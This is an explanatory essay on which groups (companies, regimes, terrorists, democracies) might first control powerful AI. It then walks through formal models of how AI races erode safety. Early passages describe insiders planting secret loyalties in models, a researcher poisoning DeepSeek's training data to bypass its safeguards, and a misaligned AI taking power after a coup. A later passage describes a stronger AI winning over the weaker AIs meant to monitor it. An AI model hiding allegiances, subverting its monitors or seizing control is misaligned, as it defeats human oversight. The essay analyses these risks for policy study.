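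Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do this, but might gain them soon. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face showed considerable agency, though breaking into a company is different from hiding an allegiance for months. If secret loyalties become possible, whoever officially owns the first powerful AI may not control it. A ministry could seize a company's best system, put it in charge of national defence, and never learn that it obeyed the company's founder or a foreign spy service.

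Company executives would be unusually well placed to create such a loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as normal business and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers also pose a risk, because they work directly on training and attract less attention. Inspecting the training data, testing the finished model and monitoring it in use could all help catch the tampering, but Banerjee and Aarne consider these defences seriously underdeveloped.

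A regime that steals or sabotages foreign systems risks sanctions and retaliation if its victims can identify it. It would fear this less if it came to believe that its AI made retaliation impossible. Its need for human helpers also restrains it, and this is the restraint AI would do most to remove.

The ruler would then have to trust the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people who used AI to seize power could not easily use other people to keep the AI in check, so a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power. The commenter accepted that if the AI took over a country and then handed power back to the people who had instructed it, this would be some evidence that it was aligned. But the plotters would get this evidence only after they had risked losing the country to the AI.

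Democracies face the same danger. Elections, courts and a free press restrain their leaders, but also depend on officials who refuse unlawful orders or tell the public about them. A president whose AI did the work of those officials would meet fewer refusals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend checks to stop a chief executive and their allies from controlling a company's AI, a political or military leader from controlling a nation's, and one country from controlling the world's.

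Banerjee and Aarne compare the danger from executives with the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. All three companies hid serious wrongdoing despite being in democracies. Investigators eventually exposed them, which suggests that democratic oversight can work even against powerful people. But exposing them took years, and someone with a decisive advantage in AI might need only months.

### Terrorist groups

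Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, describes eight pathways to dangerous AI, sorted by when and why the AI becomes dangerous. The danger may arise before or after deployment, and in either period the cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, the AI's environment or the AI's own development. For example, a terrorist who trained an AI to kill would be a deliberate cause before deployment, while a cosmic ray that flipped a crucial bit in a working system would be an environmental cause after deployment.

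A terrorist group is very unlikely to be the first to control a powerful AI by training its own. Zweibelson expects AGI to require specialised scientists, large server farms, advanced chips and a great deal of power, at least for now. Banerjee and Aarne describe terrorist groups as having limited budgets and minimal to moderate technical skills. Such a group would have to overtake some of the world's richest companies, and the size of its computing centre might reveal the project before it was finished.

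Cheaper training would not make a terrorist group much more likely to build the first powerful AI. If better methods cut the cost by nine-tenths, the leading companies could use them too, and would probably still get there first. To beat them, the group would need a breakthrough that everyone else had missed. Falling costs are more likely to let terrorists get a powerful AI later, when governments have their own.

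Theft is a more realistic way for a terrorist group to be first. Yampolskiy notes that intruders often steal or alter unfinished software, and that anyone with the right access, from a programmer to a janitor, could sabotage it. The group could also wait until someone released a system that accepted any goal its user gave it. Zweibelson cites a RAND scenario in which AGI spreads widely through open-source and pirated software, and suggests that some non-state groups might then become as powerful as states.

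Tampering with someone else's system takes far fewer resources than building one. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher planted text in DeepSeek's training data that let users bypass the model's safety rules. Controlling a superintelligence would be much harder, but the case shows that one person can alter a model that a large company trained. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are moderately likely to attempt this general type of attack, but less likely than a state to succeed.

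They expect such groups to want political change or territory, or simply to survive American military operations. A group that governs territory has people and property to lose, and might use a powerful AI much as a small regime would. A group that wants to bring about the end of the world has no such reason to hold back. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make weapons of mass destruction, is the usual example.

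Foreign terrorist groups risk retaliation that could destroy them, and domestic terrorists risk prison, but these threats do little to deter people who expect to die. A lack of resources restrains terrorists more dependably, though a capable AI could weaken that restraint by supplying the missing expertise.

Terrorists would probably also be the worst at keeping control of the AI. They would have few specialists, little computing power for tests, and good reason to act before the police found them. These weaknesses might save their intended victims if the system failed to work, but they could also turn a limited attack into a global one. Yampolskiy imagines that activists might release an unsafe AI from a laboratory because they believe intelligent machines should be free. They might do enormous damage without wanting to hurt anybody.

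Yampolskiy considers an AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can include every other kind of flaw. A malicious engineer could leave out an off switch, as a careless one might, but could also teach the system to lie and give it murderous goals. Yampolskiy is ranking how bad the system could be and does not estimate how likely anyone is to build it.

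### Whether it matters who is first

People disagree about which holders are malevolent. Yampolskiy observes that the West might see an AI built by the Islamic State to enforce sharia as malevolent, and the Islamic State might see a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy the same way. Zweibelson takes a side, arguing that the "Free World" must win. In his view, authoritarian and extremist rivals could not tolerate free societies and would use superintelligence to eliminate opposition, while democracies might disarm dangerous states, or isolate them and let them govern themselves.

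Zweibelson quotes Amodei, who wants democracies "to set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world" because authoritarian governments might otherwise overpower the democracies, and might abuse their own citizens. Zweibelson recommends close protection of sensitive AI technology, sanctions, and controls on chip exports to slow hostile states down. He accepts that China might spread prosperity if it won the race, but thinks the risk is too great.

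Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Zweibelson quotes at length, think the outcome would be the same whoever won the race. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Developers create a modern AI by adjusting its weights instead of writing it line by line, and nobody understands how the weights produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that neither a democracy nor a dictatorship could control the result. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings five times as much money and the top one kills everyone.

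Zweibelson admits that a democratic winner's AI might abandon the goals its makers gave it, and that recklessly rushing to build it could destroy humanity as surely as losing the race. His case for winning therefore depends on the hope that someone careful could keep control of the AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that hope. Suppose a democracy that hurries has a 90% chance of being first and, if it is first, a 40% chance of controlling its system. The chance of a superintelligence under democratic control is then 36%. If the democracy works more carefully, its chance of being first falls to 70% but its chance of keeping control rises to 60%, which gives 42%. Hurrying helps only if it raises the chance of being first by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of control. If the chance of control is close to zero either way, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe,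 being first brings almost no benefit. The example treats a superintelligence controlled by a dictatorship as no better than one that nobody controls, which many people would dispute.

A democracy would also need enough of a lead to influence what happened next. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random moments within a year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours. Few teams are trying to build AGI, and with ten the average gap would be about a month. A second team that heard about the first might launch its own system before the system was ready. Several AIs with different owners could then be improving themselves at once.

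Progress on controlling a powerful AI would make it matter more who holds it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that as long as nobody knows how to control such an AI, even a reckless person has a reason to leave it switched off. Once a method exists, the people most eager to use it are likely to be those who want power and do not mind risk. This could happen in a democracy as well as a dictatorship, especially if many people who were more cautious had already turned down the chance.

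Holders of a powerful AI would also differ in how hard they tried to keep it under control. Aschenbrenner has suggested using weaker but trusted AIs to monitor a stronger one. Zweibelson warns that the stronger AI might win over its monitors. Even if the method worked, it would need time, computing power and a willingness to stop when the monitors raised an alarm. A well-funded laboratory with a long lead could provide all three. An army that expected its enemy to finish a rival AI next week might ignore the alarm, and a terrorist group might never set up monitoring.

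Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that any owner of an obedient superintelligence would refrain from using it to dominate the world. To avoid a single winner, they suggest a global ban, a limited AI under international control that would stop others from building dangerous ones, or thousands of AIs that balance each other. Thousands of AIs would make it harder for any army or regime to dominate, but would also give terrorists many more systems to steal.

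## Models of how a race cuts safety

In the example of the hurrying democracy, hurry was assumed to make control less likely. Researchers use formal models to work out how much safety competitors would give up, and what would make them give up more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a technical report that sets out the best-known model, with a journal version published in 2016. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for real developers, so the percentages below compare imaginary races and are not forecasts.

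### The rules of the 2013 race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for every possible precaution. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

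A low μ describes a technology for which cutting precautions does more to win the race than capability does. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this seldom makes up for a lack of capability, but if μ is 0.1, it is enough to beat every team that keeps more than a tenth of its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know no one's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

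### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to the case where a team does not know its own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead there. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are all in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

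Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. It raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, which is smaller when capabilities are more spread out because such narrow defeats are rarer. If the team wins in place of a rival, its expected payoff rises from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The cut is therefore worth ε × se/μ.

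The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the gain never exceeds the loss, even for a team that takes every precaution, so every team chooses s = 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team keeps half its precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If μ is 2, both take every precaution and the chance is 0.

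### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level, s, based on it. If two teams each set safety at the same fixed fraction k of their capability, then s = kx and each team's score is (1 − k)x. The more capable team then wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ.

If this team cuts its safety by ε, its score rises as much as if its capability had risen by ε/(1 − k). Its chance of winning therefore rises by ε/((1 − k)μ), and each extra win is worth se, or kxe. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway, x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

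kxe/((1 − k)μ) = x/μ, so ke = 1 − k, and k = 1/(1 + e).

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. For n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to the maximum of 1, where x is the team's capability and e is the enmity.

When μ is 2, the better of two capabilities averages 4/3. The winner's safety is half its capability, so it averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 1/3. In general, with A = 1 + e(n − 1), the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)A) when μ is below A, and Aⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

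### When every team knows every capability

Now suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

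The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if the gap is at least as large as e. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the gap is less than 1 in three races out of four, and the leader then cuts its safety. Averaged over every possible gap, the chance of disaster is 5/12. For n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the formula has an extra term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

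### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The table gives the chance of disaster for three races, all with μ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Cutting safety would help it only in a close race, but would add risk to every race it was going to win anyway. With two teams, those are half of all races, and the added risk in them is enough to deter any cut when μ is 2.

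A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting precautions. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.2 expects to win only one race in ten, so making its own victory more dangerous matters little to it, and it keeps a tenth of its precautions. A team with a capability of 1.8 expects to win nine races in ten and keeps nine-tenths of its precautions.

When teams can see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own, the winner's safety is 0.95 and the chance of disaster is 5%. If both teams know both numbers, the leader cuts its safety to the gap between them, 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Knowing both numbers lowers the risk when the teams are far apart. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.3, the risk is again 5% when each team knows only its own, but it disappears when both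 know both, because the weaker team has no hope of catching up. Across the races in the table, the added risk in close contests outweighs the reduction in lopsided ones.

The difference grows as capability becomes more important (as μ rises). When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes a large risk only if every team is weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner takes a large risk whenever the top two are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. In the race between two teams with an enmity of 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% with private knowledge and from 42% to 23% with public knowledge.

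The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* says without qualification that knowledge increases the danger. In the text, Armstrong and colleagues note that if μ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still safest. By their formulas, public knowledge is safer than private for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 whenever μ is below about 1.7. At μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Most teams in such a race are weak enough to cut safety deeply if they cannot see their rival, while a second team that can see it is behind and does not much mind losing often gives up.

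More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands would win only a fifth of the time against four rivals, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. When every team's capability is public, the average gap between the top two falls from 2/3 with two teams to 1/3 with five. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the best of five is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

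Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, because a team has less to gain from overtaking a rival whose success it could accept. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggest encouraging secrecy where public knowledge would be harmful, but admit that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

### Unequal enmity and teams that want a disaster

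Enmity in this model measures how much a team would lose if its rival won, as a share of what it would lose in a disaster. Suppose a team rates its own success at 10 points, its rival's at 5 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 0.5. If the team comes to rate a disaster at −90, its enmity falls to 0.05, because losing to the rival now accounts for only 5 of the 100 points at stake. If both teams change their minds in this way, they take more care, and the chance of disaster in the public race falls from 23% to about 2%.

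*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide whether to wait or deploy. The loss from a shared catastrophe is the same in both players' payoffs, so it cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous loss deters neither player from deploying. A team in the 2013 model has more influence over the danger because its own safety level determines how likely its victory is to end in disaster.

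Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmity differed, the calculation for the public race would depend on the second team's enmity toward the leader. A leader with no enmity toward its rivals would still have to cut its safety if a close rival had very high enmity toward it.

They also exclude enmity above 1, which would mean a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. This leaves out some of the first holders that people fear most, such as a "Better dead than Red" government that would still want its own AI to work. If two ignorant teams had an enmity of 2 and μ were 2, extending the formula would give each a safety level of 0.5 and make the chance of disaster 50%.

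A terrorist group that wanted mass death would be worse, because it would take no precautions. In the race between two ignorant teams with μ = 2, two ordinary teams would take every precaution. If such a group replaced one of them, the other would do best by cutting its safety to 2/3, and would still win only 22% of the time. The chance of disaster would rise from 0 to 85%.

In this example the group has the same prospects as its rival, which is unlikely for any terrorist group. In a public race, a leader more than 1 ahead of the group could ignore it. The omission would matter much more if such a group stole a nearly finished system.

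### Luck and the value of openness

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, although research involves a good deal of luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state that leads by L wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mL)), where m measures how strongly a lead determines the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m increases, luck matters less and the results approach those of the 2013 model.

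Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting its precautions. It also affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge if m is above 6, and safer below that. When luck matters, states that can see they are almost level have less reason to cut their precautions, since a small cut no longer guarantees victory, and states that can see they are far behind still give up.

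For races with enough luck, this contradicts the 2013 warning about public knowledge. The example is a mild test, though, because at these values the 2013 formulas put the risk at just under 50% for both public and private knowledge, so luck had only a small difference to reverse. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier model that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but they consider such ignorance unrealistic because a state usually has some idea of how to build the technology.

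They suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness would be safer at first and more dangerous later. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could lead states to take risks that gain them little.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) questions the benefits of secrecy more directly. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The teams in the 2013 model cannot agree on a pace, so that model misses this drawback of secrecy.

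Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. Several states might test dangerous systems before one of them wins, and any of those tests could go wrong. When the loser's precautions count too, each state takes fewer, because it gets less of the benefit from its own. In the race between two ignorant states with an enmity of 1, μ = 2 and no luck, their formula gives a 50% chance of disaster if both states' precautions count equally, compared with 0 if only the winner's count.

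Another version lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind less than democracies, mainly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. An autocracy then cuts safety, and a democracy racing against it cuts more than it would against another democracy. The model shows how carelessness would spread from one state to another, but it doesn't test whether autocracies actually mind less.

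### Waiting, and laggards that will not wait

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and somebody always builds the AI. Real developers can wait until they understand their systems better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can also wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level at the end of each period. During a period, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing.

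The most powerful version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can win without risk, so it is better to wait for that level unless the rival is likely to deploy first.

If enmity is high and the lagging state's inferior technology has a good chance of working, the lagging state deploys immediately and accepts the full risk. Catching up would reduce the risk, because the state could get the same performance from a version it understood better. But if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the lagging state waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a laboratory race also chose unsafe development more often.

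In the public version of the 2013 race, a smaller gap always means more danger. Stafford and colleagues show that it need not when catching up also makes a state better at avoiding accidents. Other countries might then make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they consider only states that would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

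They also find that safety research can backfire, because lowering the risk of a powerful system can lead states to deploy it. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and if the state that is behind catches up, both deploy the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately.

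Suppose researchers reduced this risk from 21% to 16%. In the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%, because the states would no longer hold back, even though each deployment would be safer. A much larger improvement would reduce the overall risk, because once both states deploy at every opportunity, any further gain in safety lowers it. The example also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals might not do.

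### When arriving sooner is itself a benefit

Armstrong and colleagues assign no value to getting AI early, so cutting safety can only change who wins the prize or destroy it. Han, Pereira and colleagues add a benefit from speed in *To regulate or not* (2019). They simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategy of whoever does better. Unsafe developers work faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained. Some developers always act safely, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

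In a short race, the final prize matters much more than anything a developer earns along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets it sooner, and their rate of return is 1.5 × (1 − p) times as high. The safe pair does better if p is above 1/3.

Developers may still be unsafe, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of opponents, a safe developer gets a quarter of the prize on average, while an unsafe one gets three-quarters of it multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − p). The safe developer does better only if p is above 7/9, or about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone were safe.

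Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Above it, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below it, they argue, regulation would do harm by delaying the benefits of AI, a possibility the 2013 model does not allow.

However, Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of a setback might be worth accepting for a company that would otherwise arrive later, but it would hardly be acceptable to the public if the setback were a catastrophe. They get similar results when the developers share the damage, but that version still leaves out people who are not in the race.

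The length of the race also matters, because when AI supremacy is a long way off, steady earnings are worth more than the final prize, and the risk of a setback that wipes out those earnings strongly deters unsafe development. With p = 0.6, unsafe developers dominate when the race is short, while safe developers and those who copy their opponents dominate when it is long. Developers who believe that a decisive prize is close therefore have more reason to be reckless.

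### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the abstract safety level with a budget that each firm divides between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the resulting AGI is more dangerous. This agrees with most of the 2013 results, but not with the exception in which private knowledge makes a race with more competitors safer.

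Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that with few firms, extra resources may make the outcome safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting computing power to improve safety could then reduce it. The researchers suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

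Each firm expects to benefit from AGI as long as the number of firms is below the critical number. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than having no AGI at all. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms are already racing, that this makes a catastrophe 30% likely, and that every firm would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. A fourth firm that stays out can expect to lose 30 points. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but the firm gets a one-in-four chance of winning 40 points when there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to about 25 points, so it joins, although all four firms would prefer that nobody raced. The 2013 model cannot represent this situation because in that model one team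 always builds the AI and no team can stay out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes get its rivals to slow down by committing itself to caution, if they believe the commitment. All of the firms may then be better off. The researchers think this may help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each firm. A public AI project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful.

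A commitment can help in the 2013 race as well, though the leader has to give up winning. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a known gap of 0.1, the leader normally cuts its safety to 0.2 and wins, with an expected payoff of 0.2. If it could bind itself to take every precaution, the second team would overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.9. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%, and the former leader's expected payoff would rise to about 0.45. With an enmity of 1, the leader would get nothing from its rival's success, so it would have no reason to make the commitment.

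## Models of restraint, sabotage and preventive attack

Besides dropping precautions, a state that fears losing the race can hold back if its rival does too, sabotage the rival's project, or go to war to stop it. Whether mutual restraint could last depends on what each state would do if it knew the other was holding back.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs of this form to represent the usual argument for racing. Each number is one state's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

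| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A promise of restraint is worth little here because each side gains by breaking it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, finds the same structure in the common argument that if we don't build powerful AI, somebody worse will.

In a trust dilemma, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but will race if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

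| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, since a state that abandoned it would get 2 instead of 10. Mutual racing is an equilibrium too, because a state that stopped on its own would get 0 instead of 1. The two states could therefore end up racing out of mistrust alone.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Katzke and Futerman expect mutual restraint to be far better than racing, and conclude that inspectors checking a treaty would not have to catch every violation. But the required confidence also depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If that outcome scored −10 instead of 0, a state would need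 to be 58% sure that its rival would hold back, even with mutual restraint worth 10. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that states see being at an enemy's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that if both are true, a state that races has to overcome three dangers in turn.

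An American project to build superintelligence would first have to avoid a war. If superintelligence could neutralize their nuclear deterrents, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their existence. They might attack it before it was finished, with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear strike, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but in a race that close nobody would have time for safety. If the rivals could steal the project's research, they would have less reason to attack it, but the United States would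 lose its lead.

The state then has to keep control of its system, because an AI that could defeat every army on Earth could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To give the state a decisive advantage, the AI would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, which would also leave its makers little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

Finally, a state that wins the race has to keep the few people in charge of the system from using it to seize power at home. A hurried, secret project would leave the public little chance to stop them.

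This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large advantage short of dominance. It also shows only that racing is dangerous, and the alternative may be worse. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. A treaty would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

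A treaty could do that only if each side could check the other's compliance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that it works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence.

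Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful in their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and propose instead a cartel of leading states and companies, whose members would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Satellites also show less than Katzke and Futerman need, because a picture of a giant data centre does not reveal whether a company is training its next chatbot or a superintelligence, and the same training run might produce either. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would become harder if developers spread training over many sites or found methods that needed much less computing power.

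### When acceleration pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either kind of dilemma, despite the paper's title. Two equal countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

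Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Against an accelerating rival, the gain is the same but the country bears the cost c whatever it does, so accelerating is always the better choice. The type of dilemma therefore depends on the choice against a careful rival:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, accelerating pays there too, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
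- If it is less than c, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating is worth 24. A cost of 10 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a cost of 30 would make restraint stable once they trusted each other.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If a second reckless project added to the danger, a country could make the world safer by holding back alone, and might sometimes choose to. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would produce a different game. They also assume that both countries judge the risks and rewards alike, but governments that distrust each other may not.

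Governments can revise their plans as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Each round also brings some income from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 10 in the example above, and a round earns each country 5 if both are careful, 4 if both accelerate, and 6 for one that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, the threat is enough to keep both careful. If the chance is 50%, a country gains by cheating, because AGI may well arrive before the punishment has done it much harm.

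Restraint would therefore be hardest to maintain just when both governments thought AGI was close. The threat also works only if each country can tell that the other has accelerated. Another RAND study that uses games, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that dangers that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

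### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Four quantities decide the answer:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much worse it is to lose than to win, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
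- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, measured against the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how far the outcome depends on something other than the gap.

Each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still win, and its superintelligence is then safe. Pausing therefore looks better than a permanent ban would, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence.

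If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it. Writing s for a state's own safety level and r for its rival's (1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing), its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

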